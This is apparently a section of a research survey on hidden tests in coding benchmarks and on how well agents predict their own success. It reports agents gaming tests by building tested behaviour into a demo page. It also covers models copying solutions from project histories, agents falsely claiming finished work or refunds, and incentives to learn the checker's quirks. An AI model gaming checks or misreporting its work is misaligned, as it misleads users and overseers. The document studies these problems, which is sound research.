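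## Audits of hidden tests as the answer key

Measures of calibration and discrimination compare an estimate with an outcome, so they depend on the outcome being correct. For coding agents, the outcome usually comes from hidden tests. Several audits published in 2025 and 2026 found that these tests reject some correct code and accept some wrong code.

### How a task produces a label

SWE-bench and the collections modelled on it take their tasks from GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that a developer has since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and the hidden tests come from the developer's own change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests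 in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. A patch must pass every test.

Before adding a task to a collection, builders check that the original code fails the tests and that the developer's fix, the reference patch, passes them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this proves only that some patch can pass. The tests may still reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones.

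The grader adds the tests after the agent has submitted its work, but the developer's solution is often public. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute blocks network access and deletes all project history later than the issue when it runs the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Blocking network access and deleting history don't remove what a model remembers from training. One Django task required a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue didn't mention, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes.

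Some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Others depend on the environment, and OpenAI notes that a correct patch could fail under a different operating system or Python version. A developer can look for flaky tests by running them repeatedly on the reference patch, which should always pass. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of exposing a test that fails at random 5% of the time, but only an 18% chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time.

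A test run gives a single label, 1 or 0. Unless the developer scores each requirement separately, a patch that fails one test out of 300 gets the same 0 as an empty file. Apart from flakiness, the same code gets the same label every time, so rerunning the tests doesn't average out mistakes in them.

### The chance of passing and the chance of being right

Let p be the chance that a submission is right. Let a be the false-fail rate, the share of right work that the tests reject, and b the false-pass rate, the share of wrong work that they accept. A submission can pass by being right and escaping a false failure, or by being wrong and getting a false pass:

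chance of passing = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for stating this number, not p. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the best estimates are:

| Chance that the work is right | Estimate with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% |

An honest agent looks underconfident about its good work and overconfident about its bad work. Its estimates cover a range of 1 − a − b, here 50 points. If a and b added up to 1, right and wrong work would pass equally often. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by Rad and colleagues, which found that when training rewards only passing and test errors are random, 1 − a − b also determines whether a standard training algorithm learns at all.

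If every task had the same error rates, a developer who knew them could recover the true chance that a submission is right as p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b), where q is the agent's estimate, a is the share of right work the tests reject, and b is the share of wrong work they accept. The estimates would also rank submissions correctly. When the rates differ between tasks, the ranking can reverse. If a submission has an 80% chance of being right, but its tests reject 60% of right work and accept no wrong work, the agent should estimate a 32% chance of passing. If another has a 30% chance of being right, and its tests accept all right work and half of wrong work, the agent should estimate 65%. A reviewer who starts with the lowest estimates would first check the submission that is more likely to be right.

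### Tests that reject correct work

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django issue that asks for a date field not to crash when someone enters a huge year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns the values the user entered, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. In February 2026, it published an audit of the 138 that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imports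 a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so any solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered work the description left out, as when a developer's change fixed three issues and the task described only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of all 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

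OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgements, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the two figures as about 30%. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed. The 30% includes tasks whose tests are too weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

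Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that are too strict. They had two models read each issue and its tests, and flagged a task when both models found that some reasonable fix would fail. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. A model then loosened the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Some of those patches may be wrong, because loosening a test also weakens it. When they made the model loosen tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed.

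Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks that developers use for training. An agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, and the task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected that fix when run. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were flawed, though a model still judged whether each alternative fix was reasonable. Flaws were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model failed in all eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

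This concentration matters more for estimates than for ordinary training. Training usually compares attempts within a group, so a task on which every attempt fails gives no signal about how to pass, but a reward for the estimate still gives a signal. If all eight attempts fail, an attempt with estimate q earns 1 − q² under the Brier reward, so the lowest estimates earn the most. Where the tests reject correct work, the agent learns to give it low estimates. Zhang and colleagues did not train models to give estimates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

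### Tests that accept wrong work

Three audits, beginning with *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* by Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), examined patches that had already passed:

| Audit | Accepted patches | Evidence that a patch is wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | From three tools on SWE-bench Verified | Different behaviour from the reference patch, then human judgement | About 11% |
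| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified | Failure on stronger tests | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 from a small model on SWE-Gym | A script that exposes newly broken behaviour | 26.1% |

Wang and colleagues first ran each project's full set of tests, not just the test files that the developer had changed, and 7.8% of accepted patches failed. They then had a model write tests to find differences in results between each accepted patch and the reference patch, and it found them for 29.6% of patches. Because a difference is not always an error, the researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong, which gives the estimate of about 11%.

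Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a model write tests for code that the original tests never ran. They also generated subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. In one Django task, a program passes a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed although they would break on a numeric one. The stronger tests lowered the top system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests wrongly required details of the reference patch, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

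The figure from Zhang and colleagues is probably too low. Their rule counts a patch only if it changes something that both the original code and the reference patch get right, so it misses incomplete fixes. The two judging models did not agree that a further 37.3% of the passing patches were correct.

Weak tests also occur outside these GitHub collections. *Veritas* (2026) ran deliberately corrupted outputs through the official tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted at least one.

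Occasionally a test requires the wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, describes an operator called "is not one of" that behaved like its opposite. The hidden tests, taken from the project before its developers found the mistake, require "false" for a value that is missing from the list. Here the agent gets the most reward by giving a wrong patch a high estimate of success and a correct patch a low one.

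### A rough size for both error rates

The value b is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, so an audit that reports only the share of accepted patches that are wrong doesn't give it. Two studies of SWE-bench Verified together give a rough value for b. The 30 systems that Yu and colleagues studied produced 15,000 results on 500 tasks, and Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accepted about 1,330 patches that had failed.

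| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,857 | about 1,330 |
| Wrong | 2,184 | about 2,630 |

These counts give a false-fail rate of about 13% and a false-pass rate of about 45%. An agent trained on these labels would report 87% confidence in work it knew to be right and 45% in a typical wrong patch. The calculation assumes that both studies used the same systems, that the stronger tests caught every wrong patch and that the loosened tests accepted only right ones. The 45% applies to plausible mistakes, since an empty patch always fails.

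The false-pass rate also varies with difficulty. Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by how many of eight attempts passed, and wrong patches made up between 19% and 36% of the passes in each group. If a quarter of passes are wrong and every failed attempt is wrong, the tests accept about 3% of wrong work on a task where one attempt in eight passes and about 64% where seven in eight pass, so no single correction would fit both tasks.

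### What a pass leaves open

A pass means that the code satisfied every hidden check on the grader's machine. Because some of those checks fail on the original code, a pass also shows that the patch changed something relevant, which an agent's own tests often don't show. It doesn't show whether behaviour that no check covers is correct, or whether the code has qualities that are hard to test, such as readability. A failure may mean that the patch is wrong or that the test is too strict.

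In an August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared hidden tests with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced by newer models, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and found none that a project could accept as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also lacked core functionality. METR estimated that the four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours. Four submissions is a very small sample, both projects have strict standards, and METR's staff made the estimates, not the original developers. Still, an agent could have correctly given all four a 100% chance of passing without warning anyone that they needed repair.

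Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, describe a larger gap between passing tests and doing what the user asked. They asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table, written for one web framework, as a reusable library for another. The 222 tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. Each time, it built a real but incomplete library that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agent could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. It used that access in eleven runs and passed 221 or 222 tests in each.

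In seven of the eleven, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling library code. In one such run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed, whereas the same change broke 12 of the 29 in a run where the page used the library. One agent listed sorting, selection and resizing in its final message among the parts it had delivered, but it had written a single 1,758-line file and no library. The study covers one task and two agents, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. An agent that can run the checks already has the result, so its success estimate gets almost full marks but gives the user no new information.

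### The incentive to learn about the checker

Even if the agent can't run the tests, a reward for accurate estimates gives it a reason to learn how they tend to behave. Suppose its work is always correct, but half the tasks have tests that reject it. If the agent can't tell which tasks these are, it should state 50%, and under Y − (q − Y)² it expects a reward of 0.25. If it learns to tell, it can state 100% or 0% and expects 0.50. Its expected reward doubles although its work is the same, and it now reports a 0% chance of success for correct code on half the tasks.

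The added reward for passing also pushes the work itself towards the names and messages that the tests happen to require. Zhang and colleagues make this point about ordinary training. When tests reject only some reasonable patches, training favours those that match details the issue never stated. In *Building to the Test*, one agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the program that ran the tests).

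### Repairs

One way to repair a flawed task is to add the missing information. Zhang and colleagues wrote the unstated requirement into the issue and kept the task only if it then passed the audit, which happened in 184 of 588 attempts. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the small model's score from zero to seven out of eight. The audited collection came mostly from removing flawed tasks, and training on it raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. But real users also leave out requirements, so an agent trained only on complete descriptions may misjudge their requests.

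Another approach is to write better tests from the start. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark has new tasks and hand-written checks of observable behaviour. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro trials it reviewed, though Datacurve has an interest in the comparison.

Several independent test suites can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose two suites each have a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, make mistakes independently, and a submission counts only when they agree. The best estimate for work with a 10% chance of being right falls from 35% to 25%, and for work with a 90% chance it rises from 75% to 87%. However, the suites disagree on a third or more of the submissions. Real suites are also unlikely to be independent. If two derive from the same reference patch, both may require its arbitrary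 choices, as the new tests in *SWE-ABS* did in 53 tasks. Running the reference patch through the tests can't reveal this. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in one hidden suite, 24 of which wrongly rejected good work, and notes that such a run checks only agreement with the reference.

Tests written after submission are harder for an agent to anticipate, and they can target the particular patch. Wang and colleagues' comparison with the reference patch works this way, but someone still has to decide whether each difference is an error. Writing new tests only for submissions that passed reduces false passes but not false failures. The benefit for training is also uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches, the trained model's scores on new tasks didn't measurably change. They measured whether patches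 passed, though, and an agent's estimates of its own success might respond differently.

Human spot checks on a random sample can estimate a and b, which makes it possible to correct the agent's estimates, but this takes many checks. With 50 wrong submissions, a measured false-pass rate (b) of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If a is 0.2, an agent's estimate of 35% corresponds to a true chance of 10% when b is 0.30 and 29% when b is 0.17. When b is 0.43, the formula gives a negative number. People also disagree about tests. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, two people who didn't know the models' verdicts both agreed with only 33 of 45 flagged checks.

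A third label, "undecided", would keep ambiguous tasks from affecting the agent's training. The developer has to assign it from the issue and the tests before the agent starts, as Aggarwal and Hu's judges could. If the label depended on the submission, an agent could gain by making its work hard to judge, as with undecided checklist items. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of software with machine-checked proofs, lets agents challenge a task only with a proof that a computer can verify, for example that no program could meet the specification, so an agent can't escape a task that is merely hard. Most programming requests have no formal specification, so a model or a person still has to decide the label for them by reading the issue.

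## Experiments that ask existing models to predict their own success

The claim that language models partly know when they are wrong comes largely from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They asked two questions of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Most of these models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants.

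### Is this answer true, and do I know the answer?

In the first test, the model answers a question, then sees its answer again with two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A) as its next word. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were correct far more often than its answers in general. This held for trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems and short programs, and the advantage grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them helped with short answers, but less with programs and word problems.

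For the second question, the model estimates, before answering, the probability that it will answer correctly. This estimate is called P(IK), short for "probability that I know". To get it, Kadavath and colleagues added a small output to the model, sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict what share were right. They then tested the estimate on other kinds of task. The table compares the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code together.

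| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia ranked questions from other fields better than chance, but its probabilities were often badly off. It predicted a low chance of success on almost every story, and its Brier score there was much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always stating 50%. Neither version was trained on maths word problems. The trivia version was mostly underconfident on them and the other was overconfident, so the direction of the error depended on the training tasks.

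A model could also do well on these tests by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different texts and compared their estimates on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model gave an average P(IK) of 46% to the questions that only it could answer and 41% to those that only the other could. The second gave 48% and 41%. The estimates therefore contain some information about the particular model, but the differences are only five and seven percentage points.

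"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" bases its conclusion on probabilities that researchers read out of the model. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write a percentage, but early experiments didn't show the gains they had hoped for, so they used an output added to the model instead. They warned that models with further training might be less well calibrated, and that their work did not address models that learn to deceive.

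### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues studied predictions about work that takes many steps, rather than single answers. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed.

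The estimating agent predicted success at several points. Before the work, it had the task description and the project's code. During the work, it also had the record of the attempt up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it had the finished patch, already applied to the project. It could always read files and search the code, but it couldn't change anything or run tests. This kept it from finding out the result, but also removed the evidence a coding agent normally relies on. The results therefore measure how well a model reviews its own kind of work by reading it.

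| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, asked to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Share of patches that passed** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing patches put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for passing patches put it below 30%. Before attempting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of them, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

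The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. The next table gives the AUROC, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| Finished patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Finished patch, asked to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

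All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information. The intervals are too wide to establish this for any one model, and if there were no real difference, all three would still show this pattern one time in eight. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what is hard about the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was finding the exact name of an option without outside documentation. The agent that saw the finished patch thought its logic was sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

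Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by about as much on attempts that later passed as on those that failed. For Claude, the drop between the first and last checkpoints was slightly larger on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). The lower confidence brought the average estimate closer to the true success rate, but it would not have helped a developer choose which attempts to stop early. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints, although with only 22 passing patches this could be chance.

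Always forecasting the model's own success rate would have scored better than all of the estimates made before and after the work. That constant forecast gives a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, all with the prompt that asked for bugs.

### What asking for bugs changes

Telling the reviewing agent to look for edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch and lowered all three models' average estimates by 12 to 15 points.

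Lower estimates are better calibrated when most patches fail, even if the agent has learned nothing about the patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt did little besides lower the estimates, so Platt scaling, which can also fit the size of the correction, did better. Its calibration error of 0.01 probably reflects how little the original estimates distinguished between patches, since the curve fitted to such estimates is nearly flat and gives every patch close to the average success rate.

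For the other two models, the prompt lowered estimates more on failing patches than on passing ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. When a reviewer finds a real fault in one patch, that patch's estimate can drop below another's, which changes their order. Recalibration could probably have corrected the average estimate for Gemini and Claude too, but it couldn't have raised their AUROC. The evidence that the prompt raised it is weak, because with so few tasks neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

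On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each rated both models' patches. Both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, GPT-5.2-Codex by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Each was overconfident about both sets, so favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the high estimates.

### How much flawed tests could explain

Some of the measured gap may come from the benchmark itself, since overly strict tests can make an accurate reviewer look overconfident. OpenAI judged roughly a quarter of SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken mainly for reasons other than weak tests. A separate audit posted with *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

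Suppose that 25 of the 100 sampled tasks have flawed tests that reject every patch. GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 passes then came from the other 75 tasks, a success rate of 47%. If it did equally well on the flawed tasks, 47% of all its patches were correct, and its overconfidence falls from 38 percentage points to 26. The same calculation reduces Gemini's overconfidence from 55 points to 48 and Claude's from 34 to 25. On these assumptions, flawed tests explain about a third of the overconfidence for GPT-5.2-Codex, a quarter for Claude and an eighth for Gemini.

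If every patch on the 25 flawed tasks was right, overconfidence would be 13 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 30 for Gemini and 9 for Claude. That assumption is extreme, because the models would have had to work perfectly on the flawed tasks and much worse on the rest. Weak tests, by contrast, make agents look less overconfident than they were, because wrong patches can pass. Solutions copied from a project's history have the same effect.

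Overly strict tests can't explain the poor ranking. Under the first assumption, a reviewer who could always tell right patches from wrong ones would still have an AUROC of about 0.91 for GPT-5.2-Codex, far above the measured 0.58.

### When the working agent makes the estimate

In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks and attempted each task in a separate conversation. All of the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

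In the second experiment, the model received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task that it had a 50% chance of being able to solve. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. It could see how its earlier jobs had turned out. A model that accepts every offer, or declines at random, earns nothing on average. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

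GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose, although its AUROC didn't improve. It could already rank the tasks by likely success to some degree, but its overconfidence had stopped it from using that ranking. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed above 50%. No model fully corrected its overconfidence after seeing its own failures.

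Barkan and colleagues also found that the probabilities stated in this experiment, though too high, predicted the models' decisions. The models chose roughly what a rational, somewhat cautious person would choose if those probabilities were correct.

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than at the first step, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Claude Sonnet models' estimates improved early and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps the difference between the two had disappeared. Models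 that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

Confidence rose during the work for the Sonnet models in this experiment but fell for all three models in the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues. Kaddour and colleagues used different models and tasks, and they had a second agent judge the attempt from its record, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. An agent reading another agent's unfinished work may notice false starts that the working agent has already moved on from. In both experiments, the change in confidence was mostly a poor predictor of the outcome.

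### A newer test with command-line tasks

There is some evidence that the pattern in these two studies persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a strong model with public weights, and two small models with nine billion parameters each, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models read the description of a command-line task and stated their chance of solving it. On 100 tasks from the TBLite benchmark, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were two to three points wider.

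GLM-5.2's estimates were much closer to the truth than those of the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, but it also solved 73% of the TBLite tasks, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Its Brier score of 0.21 was no better than the 0.20 it would have got by always stating 73%. An estimate may also depend little on the model that gives it. On one task, about a server that checks login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

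The models did better when they judged finished attempts. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the records of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task and had it choose the one most likely to have passed. On TBLite, a random choice would pass 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%, since some tasks had no successful attempt. Qwen3.5-9B's choices passed 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. Because each choice was among attempts at a single task, the models couldn't gain from knowing which tasks are easy, so they must have found some sign of success in the records. These records included error messages and test output, unlike the patches that Kaddour and colleagues showed to their reviewers.

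The small models' weakness still shows in individual cases. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of its 32 attempts at a task about registering a machine-learning model, but it scored 31 of them as successes. GLM-5.2 identified the attempt that worked.

### Estimates in data analysis

Data analysis has no hidden test, so Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, measured whether a conclusion would survive a repeat of the analysis. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and answered on a scale from 0 to 100. It analysed each dataset 100 times, with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as renamed columns or a hint from the user about the expected answer. It then did the same with data that the researchers had shuffled to destroy every real relationship.

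A supervising agent read each analysis and its code and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would reach a more positive answer. The researchers compared this estimate with the actual share. The rank correlation between the two was 0.34 with real data and 0.18 with shuffled data, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 with both kinds of data. The estimates were less informative for shuffled data, where a user would most need a warning because a "yes" can only be a mistake. In some of those analyses, the agent being supervised had tried several statistical tests and relied on the one with the most favourable result.

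Predicting how a model's own conclusion compares with those of other runs is a different and probably harder task than predicting whether code will pass. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about success estimates for code, but they show that reviewing the finished analysis was a poor substitute for running it again.

### Reading success from inside the model

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it chooses each word. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict an outcome from these activations. Mammen and colleagues trained probes for three small coding models, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, on shell commands, database queries and Python functions.

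Their most successful probe uses the activations at the end of each of the agent's commands. It averages them over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and uses a fitted formula to convert these into a probability of success. The researchers left out the command that submits the work so that the probe couldn't learn from the way a run ends. They tested it only on tasks they hadn't used to fit it.

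Predictors built for comparison used the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. Averaged over the nine pairings of model and task type, the AUROC was 0.55 for a predictor that used the mean word probability and 0.70 for one that followed these probabilities step by step. The activation probe reached 0.76, with individual results from 0.65 to 0.84. A second probe, which measured how much the activations changed during the run, did no better on average than the step-by-step predictor, so the advantage of using activations depends on what the probe measures.

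This comparison did not include spoken estimates. The probe's 0.76 is well above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for spoken estimates, but those came from much larger models on much harder tasks. The probe was also trained on the outcomes of hundreds of earlier tasks (about 160 for the shell commands), while the models giving spoken estimates had no such training. The probe's Brier score beat the constant forecast in all nine pairings, which the spoken estimates did not do, but fitting a predictor to past outcomes gives it the agent's rough success rate from the start.

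Since each model attempted each task only once, the probe may have learned only to recognise easy tasks. To measure how much more information about success the activations contain than the model's stated estimates, researchers would need to record both from the same runs, with several attempts per task, and fit a correction to the stated estimates using the same outcomes as the probe. Even then, the probe might use information that the model cannot put into words.

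### What prompting can bring out

If prompting alone gets a model to produce estimates that rank its work better than chance, the model must already have the information needed for that ranking. Poor estimates don't prove that the information is missing, because the wording of the question can hide what a model knows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named the brown, fibrous kind of coal as lignite, but claimed not to know when the same question came with "Do you know the answer?" in front. In another example, the model admitted it didn't know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer with that question in front. These selected examples don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a poor estimate may come from the way the model answers questions about itself, which training could correct without teaching the model anything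 new about its work.

Training could also teach a model things that no prompt can elicit. An agent that sees thousands of its own results can learn which kinds of task it tends to fail, and it can learn to run a decisive test before it answers. Prompting experiments can't measure either effect. The job-offer experiment by Barkan and colleagues comes closest, since its models saw their own results. For most of them, this reduced the number of jobs they accepted more than it improved their ranking of the tasks. But each model saw at most eight results before its last decision, which is very little to learn from.

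## Records of agents claiming success in practice

Researchers can ask a model for the probability that its work succeeded, but users mostly see what agents say unprompted, usually a closing message that the task is done. This message contains no probability, so researchers can't compute its calibration, but they can check logs of finished runs and count how often the claim was false.

### Closing messages and the database

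The customer-service runs that Advani studied come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. After each run, a program compares the company's records with those a correct solution would have left. An agent can tell a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card when the records contain no refund.

Advani sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for two lists of phrases. Runs with only completion phrases, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", counted as false successes. Runs with only admissions or handovers, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed", counted as honest failures. Runs with both or neither counted as ambiguous.

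| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

To check the labels, a person read 200 of the failed runs and classified each before seeing its label. The person agreed with 92 of the 100 labeled false successes and 91 of the 100 labeled honest failures. The check left out ambiguous runs. If all of those contained a false claim, false successes would rise from 36% to 56% of failures.

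Matching phrases from a list also doesn't check each claim against the database. If an agent cancels a booking, forgets the refund and writes "your booking has been cancelled", the run fails and the message counts as a false success, although its only statement is true. Phrase matching can also err in the other direction, because "shall I proceed" may only show that the run ended before the agent acted.

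The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can check the state of things independently, which makes a false claim easier to expose. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain and 15 false successes. The phrases may also lower the figure, because they suit refunds, orders and bookings and don't include "fixed", "working" or "resolved". A false claim to have repaired a phone connection could therefore be counted as ambiguous. Even if all the ambiguous telecom runs were false claims, the share would be about 21%, less than half that in the other two domains.

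GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did so in 79%. In those cases, the Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Each percentage covers only that model's own failures, so the percentages for a model that fails only on hard tasks and one that also fails on easy tasks are based on different kinds of tasks.

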